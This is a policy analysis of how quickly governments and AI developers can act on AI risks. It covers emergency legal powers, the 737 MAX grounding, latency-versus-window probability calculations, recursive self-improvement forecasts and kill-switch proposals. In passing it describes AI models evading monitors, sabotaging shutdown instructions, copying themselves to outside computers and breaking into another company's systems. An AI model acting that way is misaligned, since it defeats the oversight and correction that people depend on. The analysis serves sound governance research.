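The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk while the model stays on sale only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not require this for a restriction or recall, although a company could argue in court that a recall without an evaluation was disproportionate. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. The Commission had not restricted any model by early December 2026, so it is unclear how quickly it can use this power in practice.

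In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The King makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them if going through the King would cause serious delay. The government must show that the need is urgent and that it cannot safely rely on existing law.

Emergency regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can ban specified activities, so they could stop a training run in a British data centre the same day. They lapse seven days after they are presented to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use the act even for COVID-19, relying on public health law instead.

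| Power | Earliest effect | How long it lasts | Model in training | Deployed service | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export-control letter | Same day | Until another letter | Only by restricting foreign staff | Disputed | No |
| IEEPA order | Same day | One year, renewable | Only with a foreign link | Foreign users, with legal doubts | Doubtful |
| Defense Production Act | About three months for the 2023 reporting order | While the act is in force | Reports, but no clear power to halt | Same | No |
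| US good-cause rule | Weeks or months | Until replaced or struck down | Only if another law gives the agency power | Same | Same |
| EU restriction or recall | Usually at least ten working days after notice | No fixed limit | Probably not, because of the research exemption | Yes, within the EU | Can stop further distribution by the provider |
| UK emergency regulations | Same day | 30 days, renewable | Yes, within the UK | Yes, within the UK | Can ban distribution, but not retrieve copies |

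### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how long a regulator can take to act even when its authority is undisputed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft with an emergency order, employs specialists, and receives accident data from around the world.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the suspected fault, but let the model keep flying. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA expected the instructions to keep the risk acceptable while Boeing changed the software.

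An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the EU and many other authorities followed on 12 March. That evening, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the accident was similar to the Lion Air 737 MAX crash of October 2018.

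The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash and 135 days after its first. To prevent the second crash, it would have had to act within 132 days of the first. Issuing the order took very little of that time. The FAA spent most of it deciding whether to ground the aircraft, relying on a temporary remedy while it waited for stronger evidence. No other major regulator grounded the aircraft between the two crashes either, so the mistake was not unique to the FAA.

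An AI regulator would have a harder job than the FAA, which could compare two flight paths. Experts may disagree about whether an AI model's behaviour in a test shows any danger, so a regulator with the power to shut down a model the same day could still spend months deciding whether to use that power.

### A hypothetical order to halt one training run

Suppose an employee of a US developer sends logs to the Commerce Department as evidence that a model in training may be evading its monitors. The model is not on sale, and the computers training it are in the United States. All times in this timeline are assumptions except the 90-minute deadline, which comes from the June order.

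| Hour | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Officials receive the logs |
| 0–8 | Specialists check the logs while lawyers look for a legal basis |
| 8 | The commerce secretary signs an order |
| 9 | The company's lawyers receive it |
| 10.5 | The deadline passes, and engineers have stopped the run |
| 24 | Inspectors confirm that the computers are idle |
| 33 | The company asks a judge to suspend the order |

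These times are plausible for an order with a clear legal basis. In June, Anthropic disabled its models within 24 hours of the complaint that prompted the order, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

The lawyers would have trouble finding a legal basis for ordering a pause. An export-control letter could keep foreign employees away from the model, which might force a pause if the company depended on them. Otherwise, American staff could continue the run. If Congress had to create the power first, passing a law as quickly as it passed the 2008 bank rescue would take 18 days (432 hours), about 40 times as long as the rest of the response.

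Officials could send an order anyway and hope the company complied, as Anthropic did in June while disputing the government's evidence. The company could then sue, and a judge might suspend the order within days or, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, after about four weeks. Export-control decisions are largely exempt from the law under which courts usually review agencies, so the company would have to argue that the department that issued the order exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

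Stopping the training run would not remove the danger by itself, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. The order would also have to forbid the company from running, copying or moving the saved copies, and inspectors would need access to check that it complied. If the model had already copied itself to outside computers, the company might be unable to stop it.

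### The case against relying on emergency powers

Officials can use a fast, loosely defined power against a company they dislike. Anthropic was already in court with the government when it received the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts do not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but the public could not easily rule it out because the government published neither the order nor its reasons (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026)).

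The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that it had seen only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company had spent the weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US and British governments, among others. An article in War on the Rocks blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating such claims and choosing a proportionate remedy.

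That criticism is convincing, but a full evaluation could take longer than the time available. Going 18 days without two commercial products was a small sacrifice if Sacks was right about the cyberweapon, but if Anthropic was right, the government shut out users worldwide for almost no benefit. A short initial order would let the government act just as quickly and limit the harm from a mistake, provided officials could extend it only after independent experts had looked at the evidence.

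Companies may also change their behaviour without an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while the controls on Anthropic were in force, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. Such requests are quick, but if a company complies, there is no order for a court to review.

Emergency measures are often easy to reverse. In November 2021 the US workplace safety agency issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The Supreme Court blocked it 69 days later because the agency had probably exceeded its powers. A president can also withdraw an order at any time, and the Commerce Department withdrew one in June. Easy reversal is useful when the danger has passed, but it makes emergency orders a poor way to control a lasting risk.

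### Proposals for AI-specific powers

Members of Congress and state officials have proposed clearer powers. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later proposed banning artificial superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development.

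The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to an emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Their draft is dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), so they had written it before the public knew of the incident.

The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the order would stay in force while the secretary took up to five days to answer.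 Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

This procedure is quick and gives the company a clear way to object, but the bill has serious gaps. It covers only companies that offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill would probably not cover the unreleased model in the hypothetical, and it might not cover the July break-in if the models still counted as being in a structured test after they reached the internet. It also sets no end date for an order.

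In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November, the state released recommendations for mandatory standards and oversight. In early December, a month before he was due to leave office, Newsom was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into practice faster (Wolffe (2026), *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Under such an order, agencies could prepare while legislators were still debating, which would shorten the enforcement stage. As in North Carolina, new penalties would still need a statute.

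None of the California or federal shutdown proposals had become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Days before the June order against his company, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Before an emergency, legislators could settle the assessors' independence and the standard of evidence. If officials had to do this during an emergency, they would lose much of the time that a same-day order was meant to save.

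## Calculating whether a response arrives in time

Two calculations can be done here with no more than a calculator. The first estimates how much AI will have changed by the time a response takes effect, and the second estimates the chance that the response takes effect while it can still help. Both results depend heavily on disputed inputs.

### How much AI changes during a delay

If a response takes L days and the time horizon doubles every T days, the horizon grows during the delay by a factor of

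2^(L/T).

The EU's AI Act took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force. At the 131-day doubling time that METR estimates for the period since 2023, a process that long would span 9.15 doublings, or about a 570-fold increase. The table repeats the calculation for other responses and doubling times.

| Response | Days | T = 196 | T = 131 | T = 110 | T = 89 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
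| China's generative AI rules | 126 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Digital Omnibus | 250 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| EU code of practice | 283 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| AI Act | 1,198 | 69 | 570 | 1,900 | 11,000 |
| US agency rule, central estimate | 1,607 | 290 | 4,900 | 25,000 | 270,000 |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters for responses that take less than a year, but it matters a great deal for slow ones, because any error in T compounds with every doubling. The 95% interval around the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives the AI Act a factor between about 170 and 2,300. Rounding also changes the factor. METR describes 196 days as seven months, but seven calendar months last about 213 days, and using 213 lowers the Act's factor from 69 to 49.

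The AI Act row shows how much AI capability would change while a future law was being written, if that law took as long as the Act. The 196-day column better fits the years when the EU was writing the Act, because the shorter doubling times describe only the period since 2023 or later.

Individual models can also differ noticeably from the trend. METR's updated estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, at 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, whereas doubling every 131 days would have produced a 184-fold increase.

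The largest numbers in the table are not forecasts. If models can now finish tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, a 270,000-fold increase would let them finish tasks that take one person more than 5,000 years. Nobody could build a test for that, and METR's data doesn't show that the trend would continue that far.

A time horizon 570 times as long also does not mean 570 times as much danger. Suppose a cyberattack takes a skilled person 20 hours, and a model's chance of success follows METR's curve with β = 1. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed 9% of the time. The chance rises to 50% with a 20-hour horizon and 91% with a 200-hour horizon, but another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. The danger from this attack rises steeply around one level of capability and then levels off. The danger also depends on who can use the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

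Equal multiples do not represent equal progress either, as Fithian showed for short and long tasks. A horizon measured on software is also a poor guide to other work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The growth factor is best used to warn how outdated a rule's technical assumptions may be when the rule takes effect.

### The chance of arriving in time

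A response arrives in time if its latency L is shorter than the available window W. Both are uncertain, so the useful result is the probability that L < W.

A simple approach treats each as *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits durations, which cannot be negative once the clock starts at the warning and which sometimes run very long. Each quantity needs a median, m, and a spread, σ. About two-thirds of cases fall between m divided by e^σ and m multiplied by e^σ. If L and W are independent, the difference between their logarithms also follows a bell curve, and

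P(L < W) = Φ((ln m_W − ln m_L) / √(σ_W² + σ_L²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose new laws have a median latency of 30 months and a spread of 0.6, so that about two-thirds of them take between 16 and 55 months. This median is between the 17-month average for EU laws agreed at first reading and the AI Act's 39 months. Suppose also that the window has a median of 12 months and a spread of 1.0, so that it has about a two-thirds chance of lasting between 4 and 33 months.

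1. The difference between the logarithms of the medians is ln 12 − ln 30 = −0.92.
2. The combined spread is √(1.0² + 0.6²) = 1.17.
3. Dividing gives −0.79, and Φ(−0.79) is about 0.22.

The law therefore has about a 22% chance of arriving in time. It can arrive in time because some laws are quick and some windows are long. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Chance of arriving in time |
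| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Median latency of 4 months, as for China's rules | 83% |
| Median latency of 9 months, as for the EU code | 60% |
| Median latency of 15 months | 42% |
| Median latency of 53 months, as for a US agency rule | 10% |
| Median window of 6 months | 8% |
| Median window of 24 months | 42% |
| Median window of 60 months | 72% |
| Window spread of 0.5 | 12% |
| Window spread of 1.5 | 29% |

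Halving the latency has the same effect as doubling the window, because only the ratio of the medians matters. The rows for China and the EU code are optimistic because they count latency from a published draft and an opening meeting, respectively. An analyst would have to add the time between the warning and that first step.

In the last two rows, a wider spread raises the chance from 12% to 29%, but this does not mean anyone is safer. Being less sure about the window moves the estimate towards 50%, which is what the formula gives when the analyst knows almost nothing.

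### What to assume about the window

Analysts have to assume the available window for a catastrophic AI risk because nobody has measured it. They usually use the time from now until AI is forecast to reach some dangerous level of capability.

Some of the shortest current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The table converts the results of four of their methods into windows that start in early December 2026, and keeps the other inputs from the illustration.

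| Method | Date | Window (months) | Chance that the law is in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic | February 2027 | About 2.5 | 2% |
| Trend in AI research skill | July or September 2027 | 7 to 9 | 11% to 15% |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 | About 12 | 22% |
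| Trend in staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 | About 18 | 33% |

These forecasts can change faster than any legislature can act. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. That implied a window of about 28 months and a 48% chance that the same law would be in time. By November that chance had fallen to about 22%, mostly because the forecast had changed. Earlier that year, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, automated coding, had also moved, from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

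The group has also been wrong in the other direction. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. Naam found a much larger gap in company data. The tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate were more than 100 times as long in the scenario as in OpenAI's and Google's reports of internal work.

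Given this record, a window spread of 1.0 is reasonable, and a smaller one would be hard to defend. In August, even the group's most aggressive model assigned a less than 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report three months later.

The date when AI reaches a given capability may also differ from the date when a response would come too late. If a superhuman AI researcher stays on its developer's servers, a government might still have time to intervene. The time to respond could also run out earlier. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself, after which rules for the original developer would no longer be enough. An analyst should state which event they expect to make a response useless, and why.

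### Why latency and the window are not independent

The formula assumes that the window and the latency are independent. In practice, the same events affect both. Fast progress shortens the window, but it also makes a visible accident more likely, which could shorten the latency, since legislatures have sometimes passed laws within weeks of a shock.

If ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms, the combined spread becomes √(σ_W² + σ_L² − 2ρσ_Wσ_L). With ρ = 0.5, so that short windows tend to come with quick responses, the chance in the illustration falls from 22% to 15%. It falls even though institutions hurry when time is short, because the medians have stayed the same and institutions must therefore respond more slowly when time is plentiful. A 30-month law would have had its best chance of arriving in time when the window was long, so slower responses there lower the overall chance.

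Treating a crisis as a separate scenario with its own medians is usually clearer. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI disaster that leaves three months to act but prompts a law in two months. With the same spreads, that law has a 64% chance of being in time. Combining this with the 22% chance in the other scenario gives 34% overall. If the disaster shortened the window but the law still took 30 months, it would have a 2% chance of being in time. The benefit therefore depends on whether the legislature can act quickly, and a shock does not guarantee this, as the failed US gun bill of 2013 shows.

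### The simulation based on the AI Act

The probability measures only whether a response arrives in time, not how late it is. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, which simulates an earlier or faster AI Act, instead treats lateness as a penalty that builds up over time.

The simulation uses two S-shaped curves, each rising from 0 to 1. One represents the spread of generative AI and the other how far institutions have caught up. The "burden" is the area between the curves while the AI curve is higher. The simulation starts at ChatGPT's launch. The law enters into force 1.67 years later, and the rollout then takes two years.

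The simulation's 64% reduction from starting a year earlier and 30% reduction from halving the rollout follow mostly from simple arithmetic. The midpoint of AI's spread comes one year after ChatGPT's launch, and the midpoint of the institutional response comes at 2.67 years, so the two are 1.67 years apart. Starting a year earlier closes 60% of that gap, and halving the rollout closes 30%.

Several of the inputs are also questionable:

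- The growth rate comes from an estimate that the computing power used in training doubles every six months. That measures what developers put into models, not how widely people use them.
- The AI curve levels off. It passes 98% about four years after ChatGPT's launch, so AI hardly changes after that.
- The two-year rollout is out of date because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. With a 3.3-year rollout, which matches the new date for stand-alone systems, starting a year earlier cuts the burden by about 45% and halving the rollout cuts it by about 38%.

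The paper presents its figures as illustrations of a structural tendency, not precise predictions. Its measure could suit harms that accumulate gradually, such as discrimination by hiring software, where each month of delay does roughly as much damage as the last. It works poorly for a catastrophe, because it would still rate a law that arrived just after the point of no return as mostly effective.

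### The argument that deliberation is always too slow

Some people conclude from figures like these that no deliberative response to advanced AI can arrive in time. Laid out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A deliberative response takes years.
2. The clock starts at the warning.
3. The window closes when AI reaches a certain level of capability.
4. AI will reach that level within about a year of the warning.
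5. A response that takes effect after that is useless.

The first premise is true mainly of new statutes and major regulations. A US court blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in 27 days, after hearing both sides. The European Commission took less than three months after opening a consultation to write its guidelines on general-purpose models. With a three-month median latency and the same 12-month window, the chance of responding in time is 88%. But such a quick response needs a law that already covers the problem, and neither the EU nor the United States clearly has one for dangerous experiments inside a company. The first premise is much harder to reject for those experiments.

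The second premise leaves out work done before the warning, such as the 19 months the AI Act spent as a bill before ChatGPT's release. If legislators had finished 18 months of a 30-month process before a warning arrived, they would need only 12 more, which in the illustration gives them an even chance of responding in time. But their early work would have to address the right problem, and the original AI Act bill did not address general-purpose models.

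If OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 was the usable warning, four and a half months of the window had already passed by 5 December.

The fourth premise depends on the forecasts, which are less certain than the premise requires. Even if the median window is six months, the illustrative law has an 8% chance of arriving in time, so the argument can show at most that a late response is likely.

Different measures have different deadlines. A rule on pre-release testing has to be in place before the model is released, while better backups for hospitals and power grids could still limit the damage after an attack has begun. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the ability to prevent a catastrophe from the ability to survive and recover from one. Preparing for recovery is still useful when it is too late for prevention, except in the very worst cases.

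Sienicki and Sienicki also point out a weakness in the third premise. They define a capability–control gap as the difference between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Existing safeguards may have some margin, so a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, while a constant gap may already be unsafe. They stress that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap by subtracting a law's progress from a time horizon.

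### Whether capability sets the pace of harm

A broader objection to the third premise is that AI changes society only as quickly as people and organizations put it to use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than how fast capabilities improve.

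Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They want researchers to ask whether testing could be made faster. Obstacles that delay the benefits of AI would also delay many of its harms, which would give institutions more time to respond than one would expect from a chart of capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, which could give institutions still more time.

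This reasoning works well for harms that spread through ordinary adoption. An employer has to buy a hiring system, connect it to its records and change how its managers work before the system can discriminate against thousands of applicants. The reasoning works less well when a model breaks into another company's computers, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, because the victim doesn't have to adopt anything for the harm to occur.

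The hardest case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This could happen inside one company, without the delays of persuading customers or running clinical trials. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that it may have begun, based on METR's estimate that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic.

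Cotra reasons that the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold:

1. Capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If the algorithms alone account for the acceleration, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labour alone multiplies the pace only by √2, so a two- to threefold acceleration needs four to nine times as much labour.
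3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which fits this estimate. If better AI then speeds up the researchers further, the effect compounds, and in Cotra's simplest extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year. On this view, slow organizational change outside the company offers little protection.

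The argument relies on a labour estimate that Cotra describes as very uncertain and on METR's heavily redacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights the report's conclusion that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion too.

The other weak point is the step from automated research to ever faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the METR report is strong evidence that companies will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. A twofold acceleration counts against the view that a shortage of computing power was already holding research back, but Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage will do so a little later.

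Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do the research on its own. Expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced in the group's first tests of open-ended AI research. The group sees a "growing chasm" between tasks a computer can check and tasks it can't. Narayanan adds that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and deliver new software only moderately faster. Even when people hand over every task they can specify, they still have to do the work between the tasks, and that work limits the pace.

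The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the fast view into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues' point about adoption mainly challenges the third claim, while METR's evidence mainly concerns the first. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that the slower view holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan thinks humans could lose control once that loop runs with no people in it, and considers such a loop a better target for regulation than thresholds on computing power.

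An analyst therefore needs at least two windows. For harms that depend on adoption, five years may be a reasonable median, which gives the illustrative law a 72% chance of arriving in time. For the risk that automated AI research escapes control, 12 months is within the range of current forecasts and gives the law a 22% chance. Averaging the two would give 47%, which describes neither risk and could lead a government to use the same slow procedure for both.

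## Ways to close the gap and what they cost

With a median latency of 30 months, a new law has about a 22% chance of arriving within a 12-month window. Governments can improve those odds by doing more of the work before a warning, by working faster after it, or by getting developers to slow down.

| Remedy | Stages it shortens | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-authorised trigger | Decision and enactment | Detection |
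| Bill drafted in advance | Decision | Enactment, because the legislature still has to vote |
| Sunset clause or fixed review | Decision, when an existing law needs changing | Enactment of the change |
| Standing expert body | Detection and decision | Enactment |
| AI that drafts rules and sorts comments | Decision and part of enactment | Reviews, votes and lawsuits |
| Company halt system | Enforcement, inside the company | Detection and decision |
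| Delay to a training run | None, since it lengthens the window instead | All four stages |

### Writing a trigger

A pre-authorised trigger lets people argue about a response before they need it. For AI, the best-known kind is the *if-then commitment*: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must put certain safeguards in place and delay the model until they are ready.

Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives an example of a rule that applies once a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a pathogen. A developer could deploy such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even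 keep the model. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree to such a rule, because it requires little more than testing until a model gets close to the threshold.

A trigger with legal force needs at least five parts. The table shows them for an invented rule on hacking.

| Part | Illustration |
| --- | --- |
| Measurement | Independent assessors test each new frontier model before the developer's staff can use it |
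| Threshold | The model completes half of the hacking tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours |
| Action | The developer keeps the model on isolated computers until its safeguards pass stated tests |
| Authority | A named official confirms the result within 24 hours, and the restriction starts anyway if the official does nothing |
| Appeal | An independent panel rules on any objection within five days, while the restriction stays in place |

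Without the automatic start, the official could hesitate for months, as the FAA did over the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How triggers fail

**Disputed measurement.** Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon with a model's help, so they mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the weapons threshold, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Finding out takes slower experiments at a time when the developer wants to release the model. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, though it hadn't confirmed this.

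The hypothetical hacking rule would have the same problem. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 extends well below and well above 20 hours, so a regulator and a company could cite the same result to support opposite conclusions.

False alarms would also be common if dangerous models were rare. Suppose one frontier model in 50 has the dangerous capability, and a test catches 90% of those models but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones, so 84% of alarms would be false. A new frontier model comes out about every three weeks, so a regulator using this test would hold up almost two harmless models a year. Companies would be more likely to accept this if appeals were quick.

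**Outdated thresholds.** Developers have found ways to make models more capable without crossing the limits on training compute. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem, but it needs a buffer because capability can jump from one model to the next. The time horizon rose by a factor of about 2.4 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the next jump were that large, a developer would have to start preparing safeguards for a model with a 20-hour time horizon when its best model reached about 8 hours.

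A company can rewrite its own safety promises. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Both companies were worried about losing ground to less careful rivals, so the public can rely on their promises least when competition is strongest.

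OpenAI's thresholds had some influence in August 2026, when the company paused some training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Astra was in public use by October, and OpenAI itself judged whether the new safeguards were sufficient.

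Another design puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, an inconclusive test would be a reason to wait. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make these documents as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

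Governments could plan their own responses in the same way. Transformer describes a proposal by AI experts for a blueprint that pairs possible conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policies. Officials would then need less time to work out a response after a warning, but they would still have to decide whether to act and then adopt the measure, unless a law made the response automatic.

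### Bills held ready, expiry dates and reviews

A government can also draft a bill and keep it until it is needed. Britain tried this in 2011, when it cut the time that police could hold terrorism suspects without charge from 28 days to 14. It published two draft bills that would restore the 28 days in an emergency, and a parliamentary committee examined them. The committee saw a serious risk that Parliament would be in recess and could not pass a bill in time. Members would also struggle to explain why police needed the extra days without prejudicing the suspects' trials. An emergency AI bill could be similarly hard to explain if the evidence for it was secret.

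Keeping a draft ready takes little effort, but the text can go out of date, as the EU's 2021 AI bill had by the time ChatGPT came out.

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. About a year after ChatGPT's release, Frazier argued in *We need to address the 'pacing problem'* that expiry dates would make Congress more willing to test new policies and check whether they work. Past sunset clauses give this mixed support. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, then made 14 permanent in 2006. Another surveillance power, Section 702, lapsed in June 2026 because members could not agree on a renewal. An expiry date forces a legislature to revisit a law, but it also means that a safety rule can lapse if the legislature fails to act.

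A fixed review is safer in this respect, because the old rule stays in force while officials consider changes. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 required the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses needed changing. At a doubling time of 110 to 131 days, the time horizon of the best models would double about three times between reviews. The Commission would still need Parliament and the Council to agree to any new ban.

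### Standing expert bodies

A regulator with its own specialists doesn't have to find experts after an incident. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, calls for much deeper technical expertise throughout government. It also warns that the AI Act may have come too early and could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. Expert bodies reduce that risk because their staff can change what they test without a new law.

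*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants legislation to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". These evaluators could detect problems considerably sooner. An evaluator with a duty to report might have passed on the signs that an OpenAI team noticed weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

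Evaluators cannot adopt rules, though, and their institutions may not last. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, nine years after the office warned that technology was changing faster than the law.

### AI that drafts rules and sorts comments

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. It wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and officials said Gemini could produce a first draft in about 20 minutes. The department's general counsel told staff, "We want good enough." Some employees feared that invented facts or misread laws could end up in rules that keep aircraft and pipelines safe.

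The 30 days are a target rather than a measured result. Even if the department met it, White House reviews and public comment would bring the total to about eight months. That would still be far below GAO's four-year average, but agencies spend much of that time collecting evidence and settling disagreements, which a quick draft doesn't replace.

The United Arab Emirates has a broader plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to draft laws, suggest amendments and track how existing laws work. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. With the same saving, a law that takes a democracy 30 months would take 9, and its chance of arriving in time would rise to 60%. A democracy is unlikely to save that much, because the EU's legislators spent most of the AI Act's 1,198 days negotiating with each other. The Emirati government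 needs much less agreement, so faster drafting saves it a larger share of the time.

The measured savings so far come from narrower tasks. The British government reported in 2025 that its Consult tool had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In the United States, the housing department used an AI tool to help make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, according to the *Washington Post*. An employee said the tool had made several mistakes, including misreading the law.

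An agency can lose more time to mistakes like these than the tool saves. A US agency must answer significant comments, so a court could send a rule back if the software overlooked an important one. AI also makes it easier to flood an agency with comments. In 2017, before today's chatbots existed, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on US internet rules were fake.

### OpenAI's pause and its 35-second halt

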